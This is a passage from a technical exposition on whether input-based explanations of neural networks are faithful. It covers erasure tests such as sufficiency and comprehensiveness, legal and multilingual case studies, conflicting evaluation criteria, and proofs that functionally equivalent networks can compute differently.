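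Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for gender. The bias terms alone scored "he" above "she" in every sentence about people of known gender, even when both people were women. The full network scored "he" higher in only 1.2% of cases when both were clearly women, but in 84.6% of cases with two job titles stereotypically associated with women.

An explanation by input segments has to attribute a prediction to some word, but when the network predicts a singular verb or "he", there may be no word responsible. The score for an empty text might reveal a default, as the early scores did for the heartbeats, but it wouldn't show that the default still contributes after the network has read the subject.

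The figures depend on how the method divides the gates. Murdoch and colleagues had obtained better results by always placing the bias term first in the averaging, and Jumelet and colleagues did the same before switching to all orders. For simple sentences with a singular subject, the subject's accuracy without help from bias terms was 7.7% with the bias term first and 69.7% with all orders. The singular default appeared under both rules. The analysis traces this default to a class of weights, but it doesn't identify the hidden numbers that carry a plural subject forward to the verb. Changing such numbers and observing the effect on the verb would be an internal intervention.

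### Prefix scores for language models

In 2026 several studies applied score trajectories to the reasoning that language models write before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) stops a model after each step of its reasoning, adds an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and records what the model answers. *STEP* (2026) adds the words "Final Answer:" and turns the model's scores for the options of a multiple-choice question into probabilities. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a threshold, as example2pattern does, below which the model counts as not having settled on an answer. Its analysis covers only questions that the model got wrong without reasoning and for which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

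*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the score differently. It lets the model continue from each prefix and averages over everything it might write next:

pₖ(a) = Σ P(continuation | question, first k steps) · P(answer a | question, first k steps, continuation)

The two kinds of trajectory can differ. A model that has just written "23 × 17 = 23 × 10 + 23 × 7" may give a wrong answer if it has to answer immediately, yet be almost certain to reach 391 if it continues. The forced answer measures what the model can do with the text so far, while the average measures what it is likely to answer after continuing.

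*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model made to answer at different points in its reasoning was 1.5% accurate before any reasoning, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the complete chain. In a second test, the model received a chain of reasoning known to be correct, and its accuracy rose to 77% after four steps and 99% with the whole chain. The paper concludes that the model works towards its answer while it writes, but mostly takes the answer from the text when it receives a finished chain. The last rise may therefore come partly from the answer itself appearing in the chain.

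Models that write text from left to right keep the states they have computed for earlier tokens, so the states for each prefix are the ones from the original run, as in a left-to-right recurrent network. But the added marker and answer words start a computation that didn't take place in that run. If the trajectory goes flat, with the forced answer unchanged after the third of ten steps, the model could have answered correctly from three steps, but in the original run it may still have taken its answer from the tenth.

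## Testing whether a selected segment is faithful

Selectors, word erasure, LIME and score trajectories can highlight different words for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to tell which highlights to trust. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed tests that many later studies have adopted. Their benchmark combines seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Texts average 16 tokens in one dataset of sentence pairs and 4,761 in another of full reports of medical trials.

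### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness as numbers

The tests run the network on the full text x, on the rationale r alone, and on the text without the rationale. Write m for the probability of the class that the network predicts from the full text. The two scores are

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Suppose a network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.85 for the rationale alone and 0.30 for the text without the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Both are good results. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because it measures how much probability the class loses when the input is only the rationale, so a low value means the rationale is sufficient.

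| Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Score from rationale | Score from rest | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 | The rationale is enough, and the rest can't replace it |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | The rationale is enough, but so is the rest |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The network needs words from both parts |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.85 | The network can do without the rationale |

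The second row fits "superb acting, superb script" when the rationale is "superb acting". The third fits a phrase like "not bad" when the rationale contains only one of the two words. The last row can indicate a failed rationale, but it can also arise when fifty words each contribute a little. Any short rationale then scores badly, even one containing the most influential words. Either number can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the network became more confident when the rationale was removed.

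The second row has another possible cause. A network that strongly favors one class may give it 0.85 for almost any text, including a blank one. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* corrects for this by also scoring a text in which every word is masked. As long as the full text scores highest, the corrected sufficiency works out as

1 − (m(x) − m(r)) / (m(x) − m(blank))

and higher values are better. If the blank text scores 0.20 in the example, the result is 1 − 0.05/0.70, or about 0.93. If it scores 0.80, the result is only 0.50, because the rationale makes up just half of the small gap between the blank text and the full one.

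For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues treat the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn as the rationale and average the results.

### Why agreement with people is a different test

The benchmark also measures how well rationales match the words that people marked. This agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because people made the marks without looking at any network, and the same marks are used for every network tested. If one network relies on "badly paced" and another on the director's name, a faithful method should highlight different words for each, but comparing both with the same marks would count at least one of the explanations as wrong.

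DeYoung and colleagues found cases where the two kinds of test give clearly conflicting results. The table shows results for three scoring methods and for random scores. Agreement with people runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Trials: agreement | Trials: comprehensiveness | Films: agreement | Films: sufficiency | Films: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | 0.417 | 0.097 | 0.129 |
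| Gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.385 | 0.112 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.280 | 0.093 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.259 | 0.330 | 0.058 |

On the medical trials, attention's word choices matched people's far better than the other methods' did, yet deleting the words it ranked highest affected the prediction no more than deleting random ones. That network classified the trials poorly, with an F1 of 0.429, so it may not have relied strongly on any words. The film-review network had an F1 of 0.970, and there LIME's choices matched people's least but had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Agreement with people and faithfulness don't always conflict, since LIME came first on all three measures when the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another.

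For networks that select a rationale and predict from it alone, DeYoung and colleagues report only how well the rationales agree with those chosen by people, because they regard them as faithful by construction. They add that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent. That assumption matters because a jointly trained selector can encode the answer in its choice of tokens.

### The shortened text is strange

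Both formulas compare the network's response to a normal text with its response to a text that nobody would write. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the network may have lost its evidence, or it may be responding to a kind of input that was absent from its training data, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

The problem is worse for the sufficiency test. If a 145-word review has a 20-word rationale, the comprehensiveness test uses the remaining 125 words, which still read much like a review, while the sufficiency test uses only the 20 words of the rationale, often in scattered pieces.

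A strange text can also score high on the sufficiency test. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They often ended up with one or two words that looked meaningless as evidence, yet the networks still made the same prediction with high confidence. Such words get a nearly perfect score. The score correctly describes what the network does with those words, but it is poor evidence that the network relied on them when it processed the whole text.

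Hase and colleagues pointed out that a network's response to unfamiliar masked text depends partly on its random starting weights. The same rationale could therefore get different sufficiency scores on two networks that learned the same things from the data.

The random rows in the table are a partial control. Deleting random words from film reviews lowered the score by 0.058 on average, against 0.187 for the words LIME chose, so damage to the text alone probably doesn't explain LIME's result. The comparison isn't exact, because random deletion also removes some real evidence, and scattered gaps may disturb a network differently from missing phrases. The difference in sufficiency on the film reviews is clearer, at 0.330 for random words and 0.093 for LIME's. On the sentence pairs, however, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words.

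### Retraining, masking and a stricter definition

One reply is to train new networks on the shortened texts, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar to the network. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A researcher removes the words that a method ranks highest from the training and test texts, trains a new network, and measures how much accuracy drops. If the method finds important words, removing only a few of them should cause a large drop.

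ROAR tests whether a new network can learn the task without the selected words, but the original network may have solved the task differently. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the original network uses only "superb". Removing "superb" would have little effect on accuracy, because the new network would learn to use "brilliant", so an explanation that correctly selected "superb" would fail the test.

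Another reply is to train the network to accept missing words. Hase and colleagues did this by adding masked texts to the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* credits Madsen and colleagues (2024) with using masking in the same way when fine-tuning an existing model, and extends it to a language model's main training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens. For each training text, the procedure picks a masking level t between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t. The model is therefore trained on texts with anywhere from almost none to almost all of their tokens masked.

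This trains the model to treat a mask as a sign of missing text. Masked test inputs can still differ from those seen in training, because training masks words at random, whereas a test removes the words that seem to matter most.

The same paper builds this condition into its definition of faithfulness. An explanation that assigns importance scores is faithful with respect to a model, a set of allowed interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

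- Agreement: the importance scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within ξ.
- Validity: the model's training included, or explicitly prepared it for, the altered states that the interventions create.

Under the validity condition, researchers can't show that an explanation is faithful by deleting half a review and running an ordinary classifier on the rest, unless they first show that the classifier's training covered such shortened texts.

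Agreement depends heavily on which interventions are in the set. In "a superb, brilliant film", where either word of praise was enough for the classifier, single-word erasure gave both words an importance of zero. These scores perfectly predict the effect of masking any one word, because they are those effects. Their sum predicts no change when both words are masked, but the actual change is 0.4. The same explanation is faithful for single-word masks and unfaithful for pairs. The definition makes this difference visible, which is an advantage over calling an explanation faithful without saying for which changes. The paper says that its guarantee covers only specified questions about a model and doesn't make the whole model understandable.

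### Legal experts and court decisions

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* shows that different tests can give very different results on a single task. A transformer trained on legal text predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, with an F1 of 0.77. The study compared two main methods of explaining its predictions, mask optimization and an ensemble. The ensemble scores words in several ways, including attention and LIME, and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most.

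Higher values are better in every column of the table. The first two columns use the correction for blank text, and the last gives the classifier's F1 when it receives only the rationales.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
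| Mask optimization | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Mask optimization did best on both faithfulness scores. The ensemble did well on comprehensiveness but hardly better than chance on sufficiency. This is partly because mask optimization searches for exactly the two properties that the scores measure, and the ensemble searches for one of them. Attention looks no better than random selection on the faithfulness scores, yet the F1 for its rationales came close to that for the full text. These results can differ because F1 depends only on whether the highest-scoring class is correct, while the faithfulness scores depend on how much the network's confidence changes.

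Retraining put the methods in yet another order. When new classifiers were trained on texts without the highest-ranked words, attention did best, and the ensemble did better than mask optimization.

Two legal experts then worked on ten cases in which the court had found a violation. Expert A read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B read only the passages selected by Expert A and by each method, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. Expert B found the ensemble's rationales neither supportive nor sufficient in nine of the ten cases, and those from mask optimization neither supportive nor sufficient in seven.

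Expert B found many of the rationales incomprehensible. The ensemble had selected fragments such as "moscow . the first applicant" and "family . 12 . on 15". Fragmentation was a bigger problem than length. Across the ten cases, mask optimization selected more tokens than Expert A (5,183 compared with 3,959), but Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long connected passages that kept the order of events.

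A lawyer's rejection of a rationale is evidence about its plausibility, not its faithfulness. The classifier may have responded to dates and broken phrases, in which case the rationales were faithful and nobody should use the classifier in court. Or the methods may have missed what the classifier relied on. The experts' judgments can't show which is true, and the faithfulness scores don't settle it either, because they come from texts with parts removed. The rationales would be of little use in either case to a person who wants to contest a decision.

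The study also used three language models in place of Expert B. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Without examples, Llama-3.1 70B reached 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient, Mixtral 0.22 and Gemma −0.03. The 95% interval for Llama was wide, from 0.05 to 0.71, because there were only 30 sets of passages. All three models date from around 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

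### Explanations in another language

Companies often process messages in many languages but want explanations in English for their staff. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested how explaining in English affects the evidence a model cites. The study asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to label texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, copy the words that served as evidence, and explain the label either in the language of the text or in English. The labelling tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts, and detecting hate speech.

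They compute both scores from predicted labels instead of probabilities. Comprehensiveness is the share of texts whose label changes when the evidence is masked, and sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when only the evidence remains. Higher is therefore better for both, unlike in the original formulas.

With English explanations, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. Agreement with the words that people had marked rose in 16 and fell in 8. The largest fall in comprehensiveness was for Qwen on fact-checking in Hindi:

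| Explanation language | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.741 | 0.579 | 0.334 | 0.197 |
| English | 0.735 | 0.101 | 0.612 | 0.243 |

For example, a Hindi text says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The model correctly judged that she used the umbrella because of the rain. When it explained this in Hindi, it cited both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking both phrases changed its label. When it explained in English, it cited only "it was raining", and masking that phrase did not change its label.

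Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence given in English explanations reads like a good summary but matters less to the prediction. When bilingual raters judged how convincing the explanations were, their ratings correlated at 0.67 with agreement on the marked words, which supports using that agreement as a measure of plausibility.

The pattern in the two faithfulness scores could also arise if the request for English makes a model's labels less sensitive to masking in general. Fewer labels would then change when the evidence is masked, and more would stay the same when only the evidence remains, so comprehensiveness would fall and sufficiency would rise even if the model cited exactly the same words. Masking the same number of random words under both instructions would separate the two explanations. The length of the evidence can't explain the pattern by itself, because citing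 more words should raise both scores and citing fewer should lower both.

### Keeping the same amount of text

A rationale that contains more of the text will usually preserve the prediction better. DeYoung and colleagues control for this by comparing methods at the same percentages of tokens. Later "soft" tests do not control for length. They keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score and replace the vectors of the other words with zeros. A word with a score of 0.8, for example, is kept in 80% of the random draws. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps most of the text.

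Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured how much this matters. Their correction raises all the scores of a method to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

For example, suppose one method gives two words the scores 0.64 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The first method keeps 0.68 words on average and the second keeps one. With π = 0.5, the first method needs α = 0.5, which turns its scores into 0.8 and 0.2. The two methods now get the same result, as they should, because their scores differed only in scale.

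The table shows sufficiency scores for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, with higher scores being better. The controlled scores summarize results over many values of π, so the two score columns can be compared only by how they rank the methods.

| Method | Words kept on average | Original score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
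| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

In the original test, random scores beat every established method in the comparison because they kept the most words, but they came last when the control was added.

Even with the control, random scores did better on comprehensiveness than attention, value zeroing and one other method for Llama, averaged over five datasets. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. They suggest that the models may need much of the context to do the task at all, or that the methods may rank the top words wrongly. They also acknowledge that replacing vectors with zeros still gives the model unnatural input.

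### Whether sufficient rationales are good training material

One might expect a rationale that is enough for a prediction to be a good thing to teach a network. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this with human rationales and four small transformers. They first computed the sufficiency of each rationale. Then they trained new versions of each network with an extra penalty that pushed its attention in the last layer towards the marked words:

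total loss = classification loss + distance between attention and human marks

This helped in only 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the network. The clearest benefit was for BERT when recognizing arguments about topics missing from its training data, where its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

Sufficiency didn't predict where the marks would help. For BERT, the correlation across six tasks was −0.49, which is in the expected direction, but six tasks are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the other networks showed little or no relation. Sufficiency also didn't predict how easily a network could learn to find the marked words.

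Contrary to what Kamp and colleagues had expected, the networks tended to be right more often on individual texts where the rationale alone did much worse than the full text. They conclude that the number mainly measures how much the surrounding words contribute, and propose calling it "contextual impact". In one film review, the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" scored higher for positive by themselves than the whole sentence did, so the context lowered the positive score.

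Part of this pattern follows from how the loss is calculated. Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use that of the predicted one. If a network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.2 for the full text, the loss can't exceed 0.2 when the network gets the rationale alone. In a two-class task, a loss of more than 0.5 is possible only if the network's prediction for the full text was correct. The texts with the largest losses will therefore include many correct predictions, however good or bad the rationales are.

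Sufficiency's failure to predict training gains is more informative. Sufficiency describes how a trained network responds to certain words, and another network may learn nothing from those words that it wouldn't have learned from the labels.

### Criteria that disagree even without measurement error

Better masks, larger samples or fairer comparisons might resolve some of these disagreements, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that others would remain. They construct a model with four input features and compare three explanations, each of which ranks two features highest. The table gives their example with scores between 0 and 1, where the score with all four features is 1.

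| Top two features | Score from these | Score from the other two | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

In the original formulas, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good. Sufficiency favors features 2 and 3, and comprehensiveness favors features 3 and 4. A third criterion, infidelity, measures how poorly importance scores predict the effect of changing the input. When the test removes one feature at a time, it favors the explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest, because removing feature 1 lowers the model's score by 0.60 and removing feature 2 lowers it by 0.15, both more than removing feature 3 or 4 does. The numbers are exact, and adding a feature never lowers the score, so neither approximation error nor erratic model behavior explains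 the disagreement. The example proves that the criteria can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do for real texts.

Shanklin and colleagues examine eight published criteria and conclude that they test different claims. A highlighted phrase can mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction", and readers can't tell which from the highlight alone. Someone therefore has to specify the intended claim before anyone can test it.

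They think the purpose of an explanation should guide this choice, and give the example of the reasons US lenders must provide when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and a heavily used credit line together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting an error in the credit-line record would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. The notice correctly lists the two factors with the highest Shapley values, but if the applicant needs to know what to check, it leaves out the most useful information.

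Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case. But suppose a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are. Changing either one alone would not remove the penalty, so the notice would list neither, just as single-word erasure missed both "superb" and "brilliant".

### What a good score licenses

From the two formulas, a researcher can conclude only that, when words are removed in this way, the network scores the class at 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.30 on the text without it, compared with 0.90 on the full text. To say that the prediction depends on the rationale's content, the researcher also needs evidence that the network can handle missing words, that a blank text scores low, and that other segments of the same length do worse. Even then, the claim is only about how changes in the input affect the output.

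All eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues examine likewise use only the model's scores for the original input and for altered versions of it. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival standard, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. None of the eight criteria tests for that, so an explanation could satisfy them all perfectly without showing how the network gets from the selected words to its score.

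## Why one input explanation fits different internal computations

Suppose two networks give the same score to every text but compute it in different ways. Deleting words, masking them or cutting the text short will produce the same scores from both, so any explanation computed from those scores will also be the same. It can't show which of the two computations took place. This is the most general argument for Belinkov and Glass's remark that input segments shed little light on internal computation:

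1. The method uses only the network's outputs for the original text and for altered texts.
2. Two networks can give the same outputs for all these texts and still compute them differently.
3. The method therefore gives both networks the same explanation, and the explanation doesn't determine which computation produced the prediction.

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input considered. A method that alters texts at random, such as LIME, produces the same explanation for both networks when both runs use the same random draws.

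### Two networks for "exactly one of two words"

Imagine a network that checks whether a reply is clear. It should output 1 if the reply contains exactly one of the words "yes" and "no", and 0 if it contains both or neither. Let a be 1 if "yes" is present and 0 if it isn't, and let b do the same for "no". Here are two networks for the task:

difference network: relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

counting network: a + b − 2 relu(a + b − 1)

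The relu function, the non-linear step in many networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The difference network has one hidden unit for "yes" without "no" and another for "no" without "yes". The counting network adds up the words and subtracts 2 when its hidden unit detects that both are present.

| Words present | a, b | relu(a − b) | relu(b − a) | Difference network | relu(a + b − 1) | Counting network |
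|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "yes" | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "no" | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These are all the possible inputs, and the two networks give the same output for each. Both give the reply "yes and no" a score of 0. In both, erasing either "yes" or "no" raises the score to 1, so each word has an importance of −1. Erasing both words leaves the score at 0. Each word raises the score by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are 0. The score trajectory rises to 1 at "yes" and falls to 0 at "no". Any method that uses only outputs has to compute its explanation from the list 0, 1, 1, 0, which is the same for both networks, so no such method can tell them apart.

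Changing a hidden unit directly does distinguish the two networks. With both words still in the reply, we can set the last hidden unit of each network to 0. In the difference network, relu(b − a) was already 0, so the output stays at 0. In the counting network, relu(a + b − 1) falls from 1 to 0, and the output rises from 0 to 2. The choice of unit in the difference network doesn't matter, because both of its hidden units are already 0 for this reply. No reply makes either network output 2, so editing the text could not have revealed this difference.

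### Implementation invariance

Some researchers want explanations to ignore differences in internal computation. Attribution methods give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires these numbers to be identical for any two networks that give the same output for every input, a property it calls implementation invariance. A 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still lists this among the properties used to compare methods.

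Their reason is that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and this definition doesn't mention how the network works inside. They also note that a network often has more adjustable weights than it needs, so two different sets of weights can produce the same function. Training may end at either set, depending on the random starting point. If the attributions differed, a user would see different explanations for networks that give the same output for every input.

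They illustrate the requirement with two networks that take real numbers as inputs:

f = relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂))

g = relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂))

The network f subtracts 1 after the first relu, and g subtracts it before. This could matter only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. So f and g give the same output for all real inputs. For example, both output 1 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1.

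Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line)

With a baseline of zeros, the output of f stays at 0 for the first half of the line. After that, its gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The attributions are therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5, which add up to the output of 1. The attributions for g are the same, because a function's gradient doesn't depend on the steps used to compute the function.

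Relevance propagation fails the requirement. Suppose it passes all the relevance to the two inputs and none to the constant 1. In f, the inputs contribute 3 and −1, so it divides the output of 1 between them in proportion, as 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the first relu reduces 3 to 2, so the contributions are 2 and −1. These sum to the output, so they are also the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues count this difference between f and g as a defect, but it might be useful to someone studying the internal computation.

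The disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to understand how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, and they say in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network". If two networks always behave alike, a doctor or loan applicant affected by the output may have no reason to care which one produced it, but a developer who wants to edit the network does, because removing the same hidden unit can have quite different effects in the two networks.

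Some definitions of faithfulness do not distinguish between these purposes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process". On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. They were describing the field's working definitions and left the merits of the assumption for later discussion. If "reasoning process" means internal computation, the assumption is false, because the two networks for "yes" and "no" make the same predictions although only one of them counts the words.

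### Same behavior in recurrent networks

The two-word example is easy to check by hand but might seem contrived. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with noise and several time steps. One system is a recurrent network of four units, each of which switches on, with some errors, when an odd number of the other three are active. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with errors. The input affects the output through all the other units in the recurrent network, but through a single path in the chain.

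Two steps after the input, the two systems have the same probability of each output, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at this delay can tell them apart. Recording one unit in the middle can distinguish them. If the recurrent network is the true system, about 17 such trials give odds of 20 to 1 in its favor. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. The equivalence applies only to the chosen delay, and a different measurement could tell the systems apart.

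He and colleagues turn this into a general rule about the cost of evidence. Let D* be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest one for which a claim is false, using the best available experiment. If D* is 0, a procedure that limits false claims to a rate α will also assert the true claim with a probability of at most α, however much data it collects. If D* is above 0, a procedure that is certain to assert the true claim eventually needs on average at least

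log(1/α) / D*

trials. For the claim that separates these two systems, D* is 0 when the researcher has only inputs and outputs at the chosen delay. Partial access to the inside can also fail. When the researchers left one of four units unrecorded, mechanisms that differed greatly on their main measure of internal organization produced identical recordings.

They also trained 30 recurrent networks to output whether the number of ones so far in a sequence of six zeros and ones is odd. (For two inputs, this is the same as "exactly one of two words".) All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of hidden units in each network that carried the running answer. To test a group, they replaced its values with those from another sequence and checked whether the output followed the replacement more than 90% of the time. The smallest group had two units in ten networks,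 three in nineteen, and four in one.

Networks with equal accuracy don't necessarily compute the same function, since they may give different probabilities for the same correct answer. Still, the result shows that ordinary training from different random starting points can produce different internal computations without anyone designing them by hand.

### Attributions that don't settle local behavior

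So far the explanation has been an accurate summary of behavior that fits more than one mechanism. Some attributions don't even settle the behavior. A simple case has one input x, an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0:

- Model 1 outputs 0.5x.
- Model 2 outputs x up to x = 0.75, and 1.5 − x after that.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual value. A method whose attributions must add up to this change therefore gives x an attribution of 0.5 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the output of Model 1 and decreases that of Model 2. If x is an applicant's income and the output is the chance of a loan, the applicant can't tell from the positive attribution whether earning more would raise that chance.

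Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this happens very generally. Pick any behavior of the output as one feature varies near its actual value, and pick any number as that feature's attribution. Under the following conditions, some model has both:

- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It is also linear, so if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
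- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighborhood of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen local behavior with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to both. Suppose a user has to decide from one of these attributions whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The user's success rate on the hardest model where it rises and their success rate on the hardest model where it falls can't add up to more than 1. A coin toss also reaches 1, with a success rate of one half on each.

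This is a worst-case result, and a user might do better on the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets, five containing tables and three containing images. They used attribution methods to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and a related local method sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

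Gradients escape the theorem when the neighborhood is small enough, because they depend only on what the model does there. Asking the model directly also works. To test whether a feature matters, a user can vary it at random n times and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of the variation and L limits how steeply the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries are enough for 92%. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries for more than 90%. The failure therefore comes from compressing many outputs into one number per feature, not from using outputs.

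The theorem as stated requires inputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover words that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. But the same loss occurs with words, as with the three classifiers that had identical Shapley values for "superb" and "brilliant".

### Rankings that change when the network is retrained

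Networks that perform equally well can also get different explanations. Suppose "superb" and "brilliant" nearly always occur together in the training reviews. One training run may produce a network that relies mostly on "superb", and the next run a network that relies mostly on "brilliant". Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have three properties at once:

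- Faithful: if a feature is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions that add up.)

The proof starts from the assumption that "superb" is more important than "brilliant" in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say "superb". If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model in which "brilliant" matters more.

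The argument depends mainly on the assumption that models disagree. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the averages don't differ clearly. A ranking with ties is no longer complete. The average also describes what training tends to produce, so it can't show how the one network a company has deployed works, and that network might rely almost entirely on "brilliant".

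This result concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, not its role in a single prediction. The models involved aren't functionally equivalent, because replacing or deleting "superb" would affect them differently. The result is a reason not to read a highlight as a fact about the task, or about "the" network for that task. Someone explaining one particular network can drop the demand for stability.

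### Can more queries tell two networks apart?

Real networks rarely agree on every input. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their last layer and in the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test set, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested them on pairs with the subject and object swapped, for example asking whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, which revealed differences between the copies that the usual test set had not.

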